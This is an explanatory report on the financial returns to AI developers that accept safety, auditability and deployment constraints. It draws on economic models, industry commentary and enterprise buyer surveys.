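# Financial returns to AI developers that accept safety, auditability and deployment constraints

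## Which constraints developers accept, and how each can earn or lose money

AI developers are companies that train models to write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. Frontier developers have models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Some of these companies accept constraints, which are limits or duties in how they build, release, monitor or sell a model that go beyond what they would choose for immediate profit. They may let outsiders audit their work, monitor customers' activity for signs of crime, forbid certain uses by contract, or hold a model back until its safeguards are ready.

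Such constraints are common, though most remain voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. People who run, fund and study these companies disagree about whether accepting such constraints brings in more money from customers and investors than it costs.

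### Who buys, and how developers charge

Individuals, businesses and governments all buy access to frontier models, but the mix varies considerably between developers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and more than 1 million business customers at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported more than 300,000 business customers, and news accounts put its individual users in the tens of millions. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the data firm PitchBook, puts about 80% of Anthropic's revenue as coming from enterprise buyers, meaning companies and other organisations that buy AI for their own operations or products. These buyers' views of a constraint therefore matter more to Anthropic's finances than to those of a developer with a large consumer business.

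Developers sell access by usage, by subscription and through cloud companies. Usage sales run through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer pays per token, the word fragment that models read and write. The API is Anthropic's largest sales channel by revenue and requires no minimum commitment, according to the investor site Inter Capital, though bigger customers can instead sign contracts for reserved capacity. Subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's model, cost $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. Customers can also buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where they already rent computing and storage, according to the research firm Sacra.

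These arrangements affect what a constraint costs. A customer who pays per token and has made no commitment can move to a rival within days, and the developer loses a small sale each time a safeguard wrongly blocks a request. Kahn noted that several Chinese developers have released powerful coding models for free. Once customers run such a model on their own machines, its developer earns no usage fees and cannot see what they do with it, so it cannot adopt some of the constraints below.

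### Three classes of constraint

A buyer-protecting constraint mainly benefits the paying customer. The clearest example is reliability testing. Before a customer's staff come to depend on a model, the developer checks whether it invents facts or ignores instructions. Another example is an activity log where the customer can see which files an AI agent opened and what it changed.

Constraints that protect the public mainly benefit people other than the developer and its customers. Anthropic has a team that investigates users whose prompts raise suspicion, and Kahn reported that the team had caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into infrastructure networks in Vietnam. A bank that pays for Claude gets nothing from that discovery. Another such constraint is staged release, in which the developer gives a new model to a limited group first so that it can still act if someone misuses it.

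A use restriction is a contract term that forbids the customer certain uses. Most developers publish a list of prohibited uses. Two of Anthropic's restrictions became famous in 2026, when it refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon. A use restriction denies the buyer something it may want and would pay for.

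One measure can fall into two classes, as the activity log does. A log held by the customer lets the customer's auditor reconstruct what an agent did. If the developer also keeps a copy, it can search many customers' records for traces of an attacker, which protects the public. But that copy contains whatever the customer typed, including source code, draft contracts or patients' notes, and a breach at the developer would expose all of it. Some buyers therefore insist on zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of prompts and answers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed data retention among the troubles of Anthropic's Fable model that year.

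Safety measures can also serve the developer's commercial interests. According to Kahn, many business customers understood Anthropic's focus on safety to mean guardrails that are hard to break. The guardrails that stop a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon also help stop it from revealing company secrets or producing hate speech under the customer's brand. Safeguards against model theft protect the developer's most valuable property as well as protecting the public from whoever might steal it.

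### How a constraint can bring in money

The most direct gain is a price premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for one feature of a product when everything else is equal. Claude was considerably more expensive than rival models in late 2025. Kahn attributed this to businesses' willingness to pay for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks, which is a premium for performance. Reliability testing may have contributed to that premium, but there is no sign in it that anyone paid extra for efforts to find hackers.

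A constraint can also win more contracts, or longer ones, at the ordinary price. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. His account is useful evidence because he works outside Anthropic, though it concerns customers' impressions. It also suggests that constraints can bring a separate gain by giving developers access to regulated buyers. A bank or hospital must answer to its own regulator for what its suppliers do, and may be unable to buy at any price from a developer that lacks certain controls.

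A developer that has fewer accidents also avoids lawsuits, refunds, emergency repairs and lost customers. Insurance cannot remove all of this risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. Prevention should be worth more to a company that cannot insure itself. Even so, a company can lose no more than it owns, and it loses nothing when victims cannot trace the harm back to it. Bengio and colleagues describe harms to third parties as a market failure for this reason. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale and so is left out of its price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic's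 prospectus has little on the risks to everyone else.

Finally, accepting constraints may make capital cheaper. Investors who expect fewer disasters should accept a lower return, and frontier developers need so much money that even a small difference would matter. Constraints may also help attract staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the people the company hired chose it because of some responsible practice, though this is his own account of its recruits.

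### How it can cost money

Direct expense is the easiest cost to count. Anthropic pays specialists to look for weaknesses in its models by attacking them, and it runs other AI models to screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. Those screening models use computing power that the company could otherwise sell.

The cost of delay is the profit a developer loses by releasing a model later than it could have. Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026). The loss depends on what rivals release in the meantime as well as on the length of the delay. Safeguards also slow capability gains, which is a longer-lasting cost, because the researchers and computers assigned to them are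 not improving the model. Anthropic told investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

A developer also loses the customers it refuses and those who leave because a rule annoys or worries them. A dispute with one customer can also affect sales to others. Anthropic warned that its fight with the Pentagon could lead other customers to postpone or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan.

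Political retaliation is the least predictable of the costs. Well before that fight, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of playing up dangers to win rules that suited it, and officials disliked its support for a California law on AI safety disclosures. A government can hurt a developer by not buying its products or by using regulation to make it harder for others to buy them.

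### What counts as the return

The financial return to a constraint is the developer's profit with the constraint minus the profit that the same developer would have made without it:

return = profit with the constraint − profit without it

Only the first of these quantities ever appears in a company's accounts. The second is the comparison case, and someone has to estimate it.

In an invented example, a developer monitors its customers for misuse. The monitoring costs $30 million a year to run and drives away customers who would have brought in $40 million of profit. It also wins regulated customers worth $25 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%, which is worth $20 million a year on average. The return is 25 + 20 − 30 − 40, or minus $25 million. If the developer still earns $500 million a year on average, outsiders may think the monitoring is profitable,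 although the developer would have averaged $525 million without it. The finance department can make the opposite error. In most years there would have been no accident even without monitoring, so the department sees a loss of $45 million and may cut a safeguard that is worth more than it appears.

A constraint that makes money in the long run still counts as a constraint, even if a sensible company would have chosen it anyway, because the definition depends on immediate profit. A developer can give up money this year and earn it back later by improving its reputation or avoiding an accident. It can also deliberately accept a permanent loss. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced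 AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The comparison case must also specify what rivals do. A developer that delays alone for a month loses a month of sales to its rivals, but if the whole industry delays for a month, each company may lose very little. Amodei (2026) relied on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

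For these reasons, the success or failure of a safety-minded company does not measure the return to its safety. Anthropic has grown very fast, but Kahn, whose article argues that safety helps Anthropic sell, also reported that Claude was winning business largely because it did better than rivals at the tasks companies cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon's cloud business also brought in customers. Any of these could have produced the growth with fewer constraints, or with none. Success may also make constraints easier to accept, since a company with a popular product can more easily turn buyers away.

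### Two positions

Amodei is the most prominent proponent of the view that safety sells. He told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and he has described Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company makes rivals compete on safety by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. He describes how this works in most detail for hiring. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. He claims only that something similar sometimes happens with customers. The essay *Two Anthropics* raises the comparison problem here too, since rivals may have adopted similar safety frameworks under shared regulatory pressure.

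Geoff Ralston, who runs a venture fund for AI safety start-ups, argues more broadly that trust comes before adoption. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares AI to aviation, where five billion passengers a year board without hesitation, and to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other business happen online. Both comparisons fit buyer-protecting constraints best, because airline passengers pay for their own survival and companies buy security software to guard their own systems. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address some of the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten humanity's existence.

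The opposing view is that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. According to Bengio and colleagues, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. He adds that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and takes this as a reason not to let the industry police itself.

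Anthropic's own leaders have given some of the best testimony for this second view. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder. He has also written that Anthropic gave up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, at many points for the sake of its mission. These claims make the company look good, so they are weak evidence of how much it sacrificed. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought Anthropic was playing down to investors its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

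In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety-policy commitment that could have stopped a release. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In September Anthropic committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. It left the larger step, limits on the pace of AI progress, to industry-wide agreement, although by November Amodei was announcing voluntary first steps toward such limits.

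## What economic models predict

Economists estimate what a developer would have earned without a constraint by making assumptions about how developers, customers and rivals behave, then calculating what each would earn under different choices. The estimates depend heavily on whether the people harmed by accidents also buy the AI model, and whether they can tell how safe it is.

### One provider and several client firms

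*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) starts from the case most favourable to safety, in which buyers bear the accident costs and know how safe the product is. One provider sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for the same consumers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use chatbots for customer service. The chatbot saves money but sometimes does damage, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency is then fined or its reputation suffers, while the provider bears no direct loss.

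The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each client firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and consumer demand sets the prices.

Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the problem backwards from the last one. A firm's cost per unit of output is

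c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the number of safety training examples. The term a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including the few accidents that would remain. The term b is the extra accident cost per unit when n is 1, and β sets how quickly further training reduces it. If a is 50 cents, b is 10 cents and β is 0.5, a unit costs 60 cents with one example, 51 cents with a hundred and 50.1 cents with ten thousand, so most of the savings come from early training.

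The firm's own examples count in full towards n, but the provider's count for less because they fit the firm's business less well. Tsoy models this by raising the number of provider examples to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful, an assumption that other economists reject.

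Client firms in this model spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they have only changed hands. In Tsoy's formulas, the firm's gain from a small cost saving exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

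where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is also 0.5, each firm aims for about three-quarters more safety training than would be best for their joint profit.

That is too much only from the industry's point of view. When Tsoy also counts the benefit to consumers, who get more output at lower prices, the five firms overspend only if their products are more alike, for example with γ at 0.7. A market with more firms is not necessarily safer, because each new competitor takes sales from the others, and a firm with fewer sales has less reason to pay for safety training. Each firm therefore aims for a lower level of safety.

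The provider earns its return on safety through the fee. A safer model saves its clients money, and the provider gets part of the saving when they bargain, so it can profit from safety even if no accident ever harms its own reputation. But it has to pay for the safety training before it bargains. By then it cannot get the money back, so a client can insist on keeping much of the benefit, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider pays the whole cost of the training and receives at most half of the gain.

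When clients pay a flat subscription and also do some training themselves, the provider supplies only a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the training that would maximise industry profit, where φ is the provider's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, that fraction is a quarter. Per-token fees, which Anthropic's largest sales channel charges, make the shortfall worse because they raise the client's cost per unit and so leave less profit to share.

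The provider also has reasons to spend more. One round of training serves every client, so the return grows with the number of clients, and a provider with enough of them may do so much training that the clients add none themselves. Competing clients also value safety at more than it is worth to their industry as a whole, and the provider can charge for that. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest too little. When it does, the clients would together be willing to pay for more, but they never do because each negotiates alone.

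In this model, a provider already does all the safety work that raises its own profit. A constraint here means safety work beyond that, which lowers the provider's profit even when its clients would gain more than the work costs.

Tsoy also sketches what happens with several providers. If clients find it costly to switch, competition lowers fees but doesn't change spending on safety, because it affects only how the parties divide the gain. If switching is free, providers undercut each other until none makes a profit. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help clients bargain for lower fees. But a firm that actually uses one generally ends up with less safety training in total, because no provider has added any for it.

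These results concern ordinary mistakes that become predictably rarer as training increases. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The results therefore apply to constraints that protect buyers, such as reliability testing, and give no reason to expect a financial return from catching hackers or holding back a dangerous model.

### Weak rules and less closely watched rivals

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a shorter supply chain. A developer builds a general model with some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for one use and may make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises linearly with the final level of safety, and each pays a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. Before either acts, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both.

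In the worked case without any rule, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly below the existing level. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that did nothing would have a much worse product to sell. With the rule, the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market, so at an equal split the developer can do nothing and earn 0.245, compared with 0.1875 before. If the equal split is fixed, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum.

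Renegotiating the revenue split does not prevent the drop. Laufer and colleagues let the developer and the specialist choose the split that gives the highest joint profit, and the product still ends up at 0.49. The developer takes 88% of the revenue and roughly doubles its profit, while the specialist makes no profit. They prove that in every game of this type where both parties receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

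Rules on both parties can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this, because once the developer has done its share, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. The rule makes the agreement binding, so both would be willing to pay for it. Companies may therefore ask for regulation because it increases their profits.

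In Tsoy's model, weak rules do not backfire. A minimum standard below what client firms already do changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment until it becomes so strict that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler cost formula and their omission of competition between client firms. Both models are plausible, but they disagree about whether a weak rule does harm, which is a reason to be careful with both.

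*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) adds a competitor that faces a looser safety standard, which neither of the previous models includes. An established company and a newcomer each train a simple statistical model, and each decides how much of its data should teach the model to perform well and how much should teach it to be safe. The two aims partly conflict, so making a model safer reduces its performance. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely, and the newcomer succeeds if it can match the established company's performance.

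The newcomer can do this with a limited amount of data even if the established company has an infinite amount, because more data cannot remove the performance loss caused by the safety standard itself. When the established company has a large but finite amount, the newcomer's disadvantage shrinks as both companies' datasets grow. With a figure from research on language models, there is a middle range in which the newcomer needs only eight times as much data to keep up when the established company's data grows sixteenfold. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs no additional data.

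The newcomer's advantage shrinks as its standard approaches its rival's in strictness. Each halving of the gap multiplies the data it needs by about eight at first, and by about fifteen as the gap narrows further. A large developer that accepts constraints therefore has a commercial reason to want smaller competitors to face the same ones. This fits the accusation that Anthropic supports rules that benefit it, but a developer that only wanted to reduce risk would ask for the same rules.

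The result depends on a conflict between safety and performance, which Tsoy assumes does not exist. Each assumption can hold for different safety measures. Refusing too many harmless requests makes a model less useful, while inventing fewer facts makes it both safer and better. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that customers choose on performance alone, so in their model a safety measure cannot win sales and can only protect the company from scandal.

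### When buyers cannot tell which version is safe

The buyers in Tsoy's model know how safe the product is. In practice, a bank that tries out two AI models for a month may see no serious accident with either, and so be unable to tell which is safer. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, and buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer a price that fits the average car, owners of good cars decline to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law, calls information security a textbook case of this problem, since buyers cannot observe how secure a product is.

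Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to a buyer before expected losses from accidents. Those losses are 20 for the ordinary version and 5 for a safe version that costs the developer 8 more to make. A fully informed buyer would pay 80 for the ordinary version and 95 for the safe one. If buyers cannot tell the versions apart and half of them are safe, both sell for the average, 87.5, and the safe developer earns 8 less than its careless competitor.

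Every safe developer would do better to drop its safety work. As they do, average safety falls and the price drifts down towards 80. Everyone loses, because safety would have saved each buyer 15 at a cost of 8.

Now suppose an auditor can establish which version is safe and charges the developer 3. Buyers then take an unaudited product to be the ordinary version and pay 80 for it. The audited version sells for 15 more and costs 11 more, including the audit fee, so the developer gains 4.

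| | Price | Extra cost | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, ordinary version | 87.5 | 0 | 87.5 |
| No audit, safe version | 87.5 | 8 | 79.5 |
| Audit available, ordinary version | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Audit available, safe version with audit | 95 | 11 | 84 |

Auditability turns the safety work from a loss into a profit here, provided the audit is cheap and accurate. An audit priced above 7 would not be worth buying. If some ordinary versions also pass, buyers will pay less for the certificate, and the safe developer's gain disappears once about 27% of certified products are ordinary. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that a certificate that no longer tracks quality is worse than none, because buyers take on a risk they cannot see while the seller has met its obligation on paper.

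A developer might avoid the auditor by publishing its own test results. In theory, if anyone can check the results at no cost, the best developer publishes first, the next best follows to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on until buyers can infer that a developer that publishes nothing is the worst. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI* that this often fails because sellers publish what flatters them and hide the rest or make it hard to understand. AI developers can do this easily by choosing which benchmarks to report.

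The same researchers tested how people behave in such a market. In three tasks of ten rounds each, participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any information about quality, people used the systems too little when few were poor and too much when many were. This overuse is the opposite of the mistake Akerlof's buyers would make. When the researchers showed how accurate each system was but withheld a second measure of quality, people avoided most of the poor systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in their number.

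Even participants with full information, who could see both measures, delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. If companies are similarly wary, an audited developer may not receive the full premium of 15. But the participants were individuals in a simulated market, and a company with a purchasing department and a technical team may do better.

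### Harm to people outside the sale

An audit lets a developer charge more only for preventing harm that the buyer would otherwise suffer. Suppose the developer in the example can add a measure that costs 12 and prevents 30 of harm to outsiders, such as screening for users who are planning cyberattacks. Society would gain 18, but the buyer's own losses would stay the same, so no buyer would pay more and the developer would lose 12. A developer already selling the audited safe version would then keep 72, 8 less than a competitor selling the ordinary version with no safety work.

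Better information would not solve this problem, because the buyer would have no financial reason to pay for the screening even if an auditor proved that it works perfectly. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) considers this the basic market failure in generative AI. Developers collect much of the value when their models become more capable but bear only a fraction of the cost when safety fails. The paper's examples include disinformation that erodes trust in everything online, and easier access to dangerous information about biochemical weapons.

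The loss of 12 would be smaller if some buyers cared about outsiders or feared embarrassment from using a model that had helped criminals. The example leaves out both motives, and only evidence about real buyers can show how much they would reduce the loss.

### Races

Outsiders suffer most in models where the danger is a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

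When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, all of them settle on

s = μ/(en)

where n is now the number of teams, or on complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. The reasoning is short. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, it adds a risk of x in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the two are equal.

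When μ (how much skill matters relative to skimping on precautions) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these to zero and 60%. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has more reason to take risks. A high μ makes the race safer because skimping on precautions then gains a team little.

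The race model has no customers, so safety can never earn revenue in it, and the winner takes everything. Frontier developers today sell alongside one another, and a company that releases an AI model a month late loses some sales but keeps the rest of its business. The race model fits better if, as some developers believe, the first company to reach a certain level of capability will have a lasting lead.

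*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

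In this model, a developer can also benefit from holding back alone. If it convincingly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals have less reason to hurry, and all the firms can end up better off if the rivals respond. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan doubted that rivals would respond when he defended dropping the company's own commitment.

### What liability or a common rule would change

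Liability makes the developer pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. In the worked example, a developer that had to compensate outsiders for all 30 of harm would gain 18 by spending 12 on the measure, which would lose it 12 without liability. Victims rarely recover the full amount in court, however, and the measure is profitable only if the developer expects to bear more than 40% of the harm. If it expected to bear a third, it would still lose 2. Rehse and colleagues describe liability as a de facto tax on unsafe systems. They also propose that the EU promise a fixed payment to the first developer that reaches a given level of safety. In the example, any payment above 12 would more than cover the cost of the measure.

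Which company in the supply chain pays matters less. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the client firms to the provider changes neither the amount of safety training nor anyone's profit, because the provider charges a higher fee to compensate. New liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also reduces the total profit that justifies spending on safety. Tsoy expects the first effect to be larger when training can prevent most of the accidents. Liability is also a weak incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns.

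If a common rule requires every developer to take the measure that costs 12, none can undercut the others by skipping it. In the example, developers would still have to absorb the cost, because buyers already pay as much as the product is worth to them. Where competition has pushed prices below that point, developers could pass on at least part of the cost. Developers might therefore support a rule that costs them money if the alternative is to bear the cost alone or to race their competitors.

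### How much the numbers tell us

These models are better at showing the direction of an incentive than its strength, because their figures come mostly from convenient assumptions. The safety levels of 0.5 and 0.49 in Laufer and colleagues' case have no unit, so the drop can't be converted into a number of accidents. The 50% and 80% in the race model are not forecasts. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a measured figure for how language models improve with more data, but they apply it to a much simpler kind of model.

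Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its result. If the safe version in the worked example reduced a buyer's losses to 10 instead of 5, it would sell for only 10 more than the ordinary one, and the audited developer would lose 1 instead of gaining 4. A buyer of AI would need long records of rare accidents to know which figure was closer, and AI models change too quickly for such records to build up.

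Tsoy's results are just as sensitive to ρ, which measures how well a provider's general safety training carries over to a client's own business. In the subscription case, a provider with half of the bargaining power supplies 42% of the best amount of safety training if ρ is 0.2, 25% if it is 0.5, and 3% if it is 0.8. Tsoy does not estimate ρ. A provider could measure it on its own models, but it would also have to know how much of each client's saving it recovers in fees, and those contracts are private.

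The models are still useful for testing general claims. Providers could be held up in bargaining, which challenges the claim that the market will supply enough safety because accidents cost buyers money. The claim that competition always erodes safety has to account for Tsoy's client firms, which compete hard yet spend more on safety than is best for their industry. The models can't predict the return to a particular constraint, because it depends on what real buyers can see and are willing to pay for.

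## What business buyers say in surveys and experiments

Researchers survey business buyers, asking them to name or rank their reasons for choosing an AI developer. They also run choice experiments, in which buyers pick between hypothetical products at different prices, to estimate how much buyers would pay for each feature.

### Surveys of enterprise buyers

Two venture capital firms with shares in rival developers run the best-known surveys. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted Menlo's November 2024 results, and *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer survey. *Changing of the guard*, an article on the German technology site heise, gives that survey's figures on why companies change supplier. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*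 (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a16z's latest survey.

Research firms that sell data and advice to technology suppliers run other surveys, including Futurum Group's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) and IDC's *How service provider selection criteria have shifted* (2026). Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform*, which an AI system wrote and no editor checked, has newer figures. Nscale, which rents out computing capacity for AI, published a survey of European buyers.

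| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, November 2024, quoted by Willison | Organisations using language models | Reasons for moving to a new model | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, expanded capabilities 41% |
| Menlo, mid-2025, reported by heise | Over 150 technical leaders at start-ups and enterprises | Reasons for changing supplier | Performance 61%, price 36%, security and compliance 22% |
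| Futurum Group, June 2025 | 876 decision-makers | Criteria for choosing an AI supplier | AI expertise 52%, data handling and privacy 51%, price 45%, deployment and support 43%, regulatory compliance expertise 17% |
| IDC, August 2025 | 700 European organisations | Criteria for choosing an IT service provider | AI capabilities first, up from sixth in 2023 |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Whether they prefer established suppliers, and why | 65% do, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simple procurement |
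| Futurum Group, first half of 2026 | 820 decision-makers | Main challenges in adopting generative AI | Reliability and invented facts 55%, privacy and security 53% |
| Nscale | 1,250 European AI decision-makers | Criteria for choosing a supplier | Security and speed, then local control of data and systems, ahead of cost |

Security or data protection ranked above price in three of these surveys and below it in Menlo's 2025 survey. Expertise in regulatory compliance scored much lower than privacy among Futurum's respondents, although a company may care about compliance and expect its own lawyers to handle it.

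Menlo's two surveys are weak evidence that interest in security fell by half within a year, because the 2024 answer combined security with safety, while the 2025 answer combined it with compliance. Only 11% of the 2025 respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, so if only they answered the question, the 2025 percentages describe fewer than about twenty people. Reasons for switching also reflect only differences between suppliers. A bank whose old and new suppliers both pass its security review will not name security as its reason for moving, even if it would never have bought from a supplier that failed.

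The a16z surveys are similarly mixed. a16z (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. It concluded that security and cost had "gained ground on overall accuracy and reliability" as criteria for choosing a model (quoted in Cottrill Research's *Andreessen Horowitz*). By January 2026, Wang and colleagues were attributing Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models, which three-quarters of its customers in the survey were using. They also found that closed models' greater capability justified the higher price where they cost more than open models, which customers can download.

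Because Menlo profits if Anthropic looks strong and a16z profits if OpenAI does, their agreement on the importance of capability is more persuasive than either firm's word alone. Both may still share a bias towards companies that adopt AI early. Wang and colleagues disclose that their respondents came from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and may over-represent advanced users.

Nscale's result needs more caution, because local control is one of the advantages a European computing company can sell over an American one. Its survey also asked about foreign laws that could expose a company's data, and such laws worried 81% of the British respondents. If respondents answered that question before ranking the criteria, it could have led them to rank local control higher.

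### What buyers mean by trust

"Trust" in these surveys mostly concerns whether the product works and whether the buyer's data is safe. In the a16z survey, 54% of respondents said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI, partly because they trusted these models more for their accuracy and ability to explain their answers. Data security was one reason respondents preferred closed models. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024, which Wang and colleagues took as another sign of trust.

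The 65% who preferred established suppliers were thinking of companies like Microsoft, whose software they already used. Their trust came from familiarity as much as from a developer's safety measures. A cautious start-up would not benefit from that familiarity and might lose sales to a less cautious company with more customers.

*The AI trust dividend* (Costello, Golbin Blumenfeld and Vilain, 2026), written for the professional services firm PwC, argues that trust brings faster product development and better returns. Trust here means trust in the buyer's own controls, such as rules on which staff may use which tools and who can shut a system down, and PwC sells help with such controls. The paper reports that the companies most "fit" for AI get 7.2 times as much revenue and efficiency from it as others. This comparison between companies does not isolate the effect of controls, and it is not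 evidence about which developer they buy from.

All these answers are evidence of demand for constraints that protect the buyer. None of the surveys asked whether buyers would favour a developer that catches hackers or holds back a dangerous model. Menlo's 2024 "security and safety" category might include such concerns, but nobody can separate them from worries about leaked files.

The Ethical Tech Project's *Ethical Tech is Good for Business* cites Anthropic's growth as evidence that companies choose AI based on trust and safety. The group campaigns for ethical technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The paper's list of Anthropic's safety features includes both a lower rate of invented facts, which customers would notice, and teams that investigate suspicious users, which most customers would not. It also cites a Harvard Business Review study in which only 6% of companies fully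 trusted AI agents to run core business processes by themselves. This suggests a large unmet demand for reliability, which benefits the buyer.

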